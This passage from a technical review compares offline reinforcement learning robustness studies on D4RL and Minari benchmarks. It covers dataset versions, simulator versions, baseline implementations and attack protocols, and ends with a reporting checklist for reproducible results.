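| Hopper dataset | Episodes, v0 | Episodes, v1 | Episodes, v2 | TD3+BC on v0 | TD3+BC on v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| medium | 3,064 | 6,328 | 2,187 | 99.5 | 59.3 |
| medium-replay ("mixed" in v0) | 1,250 | 1,151 | 2,041 | 31.4 | 60.9 |
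| medium-expert | 2,277 | 8,163 | 3,214 | 112.2 | 98.0 |
| expert | 1,029 | 1,836 | 1,028 | 112.2 | 107.8 |

Neither version is simply harder. Moving from v0 to v2 costs TD3+BC 40 points on medium data and gains it 30 on medium-replay data.

The dataset version also changes the gap between algorithms. On v0 medium data, behaviour cloning scores 30.0 and TD3+BC 99.5. On v2, Tarasov and colleagues measured 53.5 and 60.4, so TD3+BC's lead shrinks from about 70 points to about 7. Comparing a new method on v2 with a published v0 baseline could show a large gain or loss where there is none. Fujimoto and Gu therefore reran TD3+BC on v2 before comparing it with the Decision Transformer.

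The composition of the medium-expert dataset differs between D4RL versions. In v1 and v2, it has almost exactly as many episodes as the medium and expert datasets combined. In v0, it has 2,277 episodes and the other two have 4,093 combined, so it cannot contain all the episodes from both.

Episode counts can identify which version of a D4RL dataset a paper used when its scores cannot. Xu and colleagues, who tested the Robust Decision Transformer, kept 10 per cent of the trajectories in the Hopper medium-replay dataset, which left 204. That fits v2, which has 2,041 episodes. The same percentage would have left 125 trajectories from v0 and 115 from v1.

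The later versions of the Hopper datasets, v1 and v2, also record the simulator's internal positions and velocities. Those collected from a single medium or expert policy include that policy's network weights, so researchers could attack the online-trained policy that produced the data. The motor-fault experiments lack this comparison.

### When the simulator changes

A D4RL agent's score depends on three layers of software. MuJoCo computes the physics. A wrapper, originally mujoco-py, lets Python programs use MuJoCo. Gym, or its maintained successor Gymnasium, defines the task, including the observations, the reward and the conditions that end an episode. A change in any layer can change the return even when the agent is the same.

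Fujimoto and Gu used MuJoCo 1.50 and Gym 0.17.0. The robomimic team reran several algorithms on the v2 data with mujoco-py 2.1.2.14 and Gym 0.24.1. Most of their results matched the published ones. They suspect that the mujoco-py version caused the handful of mismatches on HalfCheetah, but they also ran 50 episodes per evaluation instead of 10, so the cause is not certain. For TD3+BC on HalfCheetah's medium data, the scores were 47.9 and 48.3. A difference this small cannot explain a score that halves under attack, but it could account for one defence's half-point lead over another.

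An offline agent tested in a new simulator version also faces slightly different physics even in its "clean" test, because its training data were recorded in the old version. The v2 data include internal positions and velocities, so a researcher can measure this shift by placing the robot in a recorded state, applying the recorded action and comparing the result with the recorded next state. If the discrepancy is much smaller than the disturbances under study, the simulator version hardly matters.

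### Minari's rebuilt datasets

The Farama Foundation, which maintains Gymnasium, set out to recreate the D4RL datasets with revised environments and host them in a library called Minari. It does not plan to recreate some parts of D4RL, including the Flow traffic tasks, which the maintainers say hardly anyone used.

The new datasets follow the same principles as D4RL's, but the Farama Foundation states that not all of them are identical to the originals. Its D4RL collection covers mazes, the robot hand and the kitchen, while the walking robots have a separate collection with new recordings. According to *Expert*, the Farama Foundation's page for the Hopper's expert data, the Hopper recordings contain 1,086 episodes and 999,164 steps from a soft actor-critic agent trained for 25 million steps on version 5 of the environment.

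Farama Foundation's *MuJoCo Hopper* lists only expert, medium and simple datasets. Minari has no medium-replay dataset for Hopper, so researchers who move the usual data-corruption tests there have to corrupt a different dataset.

The scores need conversion too, because Minari's HalfCheetah expert is stronger than D4RL's. An agent that matches Minari's expert scores 100 on Minari's scale and about 133 on D4RL's. In *Missing min and max scores in mujoco dataset for normalized score*, Cordioli, a Minari user, reported that Minari's scoring function failed on the Hopper medium data because the reference returns were missing. Anyone who substitutes D4RL's reference returns gets a third kind of score, which uses Minari's data but D4RL's scale.

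Hyperparameters may not carry over from D4RL to Minari either. Another user, perrin-isir, reported that IQL solved D4RL's AntMaze tasks but failed on Minari's versions with the same hyperparameters, and that switching to an older MuJoCo release did not help. This is one report, but it is a reason to retune a baseline on Minari before attacking it.

### Different agents under one name

Even on identical data, "EDAC" or "CQL" can refer to quite different agents. In the RORL study, for example, Yang and colleagues ran EDAC with fewer critics than the original and made some other changes. The next table compares their agents' scores with the published ones.

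| Dataset | EDAC, published | EDAC with ten critics |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 101.6 | 103.6 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 110.7 | 58.1 |
| Hopper, expert | 110.1 | 77.0 |
| Walker2d, medium | 92.5 | 87.6 |
| Walker2d, expert | 115.1 | 57.8 |

A defence compared with the ten-critic agent on medium-expert data would lead by about 50 points even without an attack. Yang and colleagues ran their attack tests on medium data, where the clean scores are close to the published ones.

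The choice of checkpoint can matter just as much. When Tarasov and colleagues ran SAC-N on hopper-medium-v2, the last policy averaged 40.8 and the best policy during training averaged 101.8. The RORL study's ten-critic version of SAC-N scored 0.8 on the same dataset.

Tarasov and colleagues also found that settings do not always transfer between software frameworks. Their versions of IQL and CQL use PyTorch, and settings from the JAX reference versions sometimes performed much worse there, for example with IQL on the Hopper. They describe CQL as extremely sensitive to its settings and had to tune it heavily for each group of tasks.

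Design details can change scores more than the effects that robustness studies measure. ReBRAC is TD3+BC with a set of later design choices, which *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tarasov et al., 2023) calls "seemingly minor". In that paper's tests on Hopper's medium dataset, these choices raised the clean score from 60.4 to 102.3, whereas the actor defence of Nguyen and colleagues raised TD3+BC's average score under the minimum-Q attack by 6.4 points.

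### When matching clean scores mislead

Different clean scores are a good reason not to compare two papers' robustness results. Matching clean scores only weakly support a comparison, because agents that perform equally well without perturbations can still respond differently to them.

Robustness results from two papers may not be comparable if only one normalises the policy's inputs, even when their clean scores are similar. Fujimoto and Gu added normalisation to CQL and found that it generally had little effect on the score. But if an attack perturbs the normalised input, the same perturbation size corresponds to a different physical disturbance than it would without normalisation.

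The number of critics also affects whether results can be compared. Yang and colleagues trained RORL on Walker2d with 6, 8 and 10 critics. The three versions performed similarly without an attack, but the ten-critic version performed considerably better as the attack grew stronger. If EDAC behaves the same way, its ten-critic version on the Hopper may match the published agent's clean score but be less robust. Part of RORL's lead over EDAC would then come from EDAC having fewer critics than in its published version, although the comparison was fair in that both agents had ten.

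### The main protocols side by side

The table summarises seven protocols. "Probably" marks a version inferred from scores.

| Study | What is disturbed | Size and units | What the attacker uses | Data | Runs and summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues (RORL) | observations | 0 to 0.3, normalised | the agent's policy and critics | medium, v2; three walking robots | 4 seeds; mean over sizes |
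| Nguyen and colleagues | observations | 0.05, units not stated | the agent's policy, with its critic or a new one | medium-replay, medium-expert and expert, probably v0; three walking robots | 5 seeds; interquartile mean |
| Yang and Xu (DMBP) | observations | 0.05 to 0.15, raw | the agent's policy and critic | several types, probably v2; mainly walking robots | mean over five checkpoints |
| Ayabe and colleagues | motor torques | up to 30 or 50% of the command | returns from whole episodes | medium, medium-expert and expert, probably v2; Hopper, HalfCheetah, Ant | 1,000 episodes; mean raw return |
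| Panaganti and colleagues | physics | one parameter at a time, in its own units | no attacker | medium, version unclear; Hopper, HalfCheetah | curve of mean returns |
| Yang and colleagues (RIQL) | training records | 30% of records, up to one standard deviation for states | a critic trained on clean data | medium-replay, probably v2; mainly walking robots | 4 seeds; mean |
| Xu and colleagues | training records, then observations | 30% of records; 0.1 to 0.5 at test time | a separate IQL policy at test time | full and reduced data, v2 for the Hopper; walking, kitchen and hand tasks | mean score |

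No two rows match in every column. The first three all disturb observations, but they differ in units, data, summary and search strength.

### One comparison worked through

CQL on Walker2d looks like a good candidate for a comparison because the RORL study and Nguyen and colleagues both tested it under an action-difference attack, which Nguyen's paper calls the "actor attack".

| | Nguyen and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
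|---|---|---|
| Training data | three datasets pooled, probably v0 | medium, v2 |
| Clean score | 55.8, pooled | 79.5 in the benchmark results |
| Measure of action change | Kullback–Leibler divergence | a symmetric version of it |
| Search | five gradient steps | gradient ascent, number of steps not given for this test |
| Perturbation size | 0.05 | 100 sizes from 0 to 0.15 |
| Units | not stated | normalised |
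| Ball | norm not stated | l-infinity |
| Training steps | 500,000 | 3 million |

The clean scores already rule out a direct comparison, and they also support the inference about versions. If every CQL run matched the v2 averages in the RORL paper, the pooled interquartile mean would be about 102. If they matched Fujimoto and Gu's v0 figures, it would be about 64, much closer to 55.8.

The CQL agents probably also differ. Nguyen and colleagues used networks with two hidden layers and a policy learning rate of 0.0003. The CQL settings that Fujimoto and Gu took from the original work have three layers and a policy learning rate of 0.00003. When Fujimoto and Gu removed these and other implementation details from CQL, scores dropped sharply on many tasks.

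At test time, the original CQL samples ten actions and takes the one with the highest critic value. The false observation therefore affects both the policy and the critic, but the attack maximises only the change in the policy, so it does not target the whole agent. Neither paper states whether the CQL agent it attacked chose actions this way.

Ignoring these differences would make undefended CQL seem more robust than RORL, which was designed to resist such attacks. CQL retains 77 per cent of its score in Nguyen and colleagues' test, falling from 55.8 to 42.9, while RORL keeps only 60 per cent of its uniform-noise score on Walker2d under the gradient-based attack. But the CQL figure comes from a single small perturbation and five gradient steps, whereas the RORL figure averages results over perturbation sizes up to 0.3 with a much stronger search.

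The two papers agree on one qualitative result, that an undefended CQL agent on Walker2d loses a substantial part of its score when an attacker chooses small observation errors to change its actions. Since the papers differ in data, training and search, their agreement makes it less likely that the weakness comes from one particular setup. The size of the loss at a given ε cannot be compared between the papers, and neither can CQL's rank against TD3+BC, which the RORL study did not test in this way.

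The comparison could be fixed with moderate effort, since the RORL code is public. A researcher could train CQL on the v2 medium data, confirm a clean score near 80, and run both attacks on the same agents at the same normalised sizes. Any remaining gap would then come from the attacks.

### Shared benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Shared protocols exist for parts of the problem. The most widely reused are the data-corruption tests from the RIQL study, which were the starting point for later work on sequence models, data repair, optimisers and online fine-tuning. RIQL's own scores still vary widely between these papers. The tests specify how to corrupt the data, but papers can still differ in their training code, storage format and choice of settings.

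ODRL, by Lyu and colleagues, comes closest to a standard for testing offline agents under changed physics, and several studies from 2025 and 2026 use its categories. There is no equivalent standard for observation attacks. Researchers often compare with RORL, but they choose their own perturbation sizes, units and search methods.

General robustness suites are mostly for agents that learn by interaction. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers more than sixty tasks and a common way to disturb observations, rewards, actions and the environment. RRLS covers worst-case physics, and RoAd-RL covers attacks and defences. Offline RL researchers could borrow disturbances from any of these suites, but they would still have to hold the training data fixed. To compare their results with earlier D4RL results, they would also need the old environments.

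Researchers have only just begun to move to OGBench. Houssaini and colleagues ran their 2026 corruption tests there but kept D4RL for ordinary scores. The 2025 studies of data repair, sharpness-aware training and online fine-tuning stayed with D4RL. OGBench would offer harder tasks and a chance to start again with consistent versions, but its results would not be directly comparable with existing ones. A study that reported one shared algorithm on both benchmarks, under the same disturbance, would help relate the two sets of results.

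### A reporting checklist

- Name the dataset version and give the number of episodes. TD3+BC scores about 25 on one version of Walker2d's medium-replay data and 82 on another.
- List the simulator, wrapper and environment versions, together with the reference returns. The same HalfCheetah agent can score 100 on Minari's scale and 133 on D4RL's.
- Report the clean score of the agents that face the attack. RORL's published clean and attacked scores come from agents with different training settings.
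- State every change to a baseline. EDAC lost half its score on one Hopper dataset in a version with fewer critics and other altered settings.
- Give the perturbation size in physical units or standard deviations for each reading, with the norm or the shape of the noise. A raw 0.1 is nearly two standard deviations for the Hopper's torso angle and almost nothing for its foot velocity.
- Print the attack's formula, the number of search steps and the source of its networks. Replacing random draws with gradient steps nearly halved EDAC's score on Walker2d.
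- For corrupted data, say how the records are stored. Corrupting 30 per cent of states affects 30 per cent of separately stored transitions but 51 per cent of those cut from trajectories.
- Publish the score of each training run under each attack. Five Hopper agents with nearly equal clean scores had a standard deviation of 44.5 points under the robust critic attack.
- Say how many settings the researchers tried and which test decided between them. Picking the best of five useless defence weights could have produced an apparent gain of 20 points.
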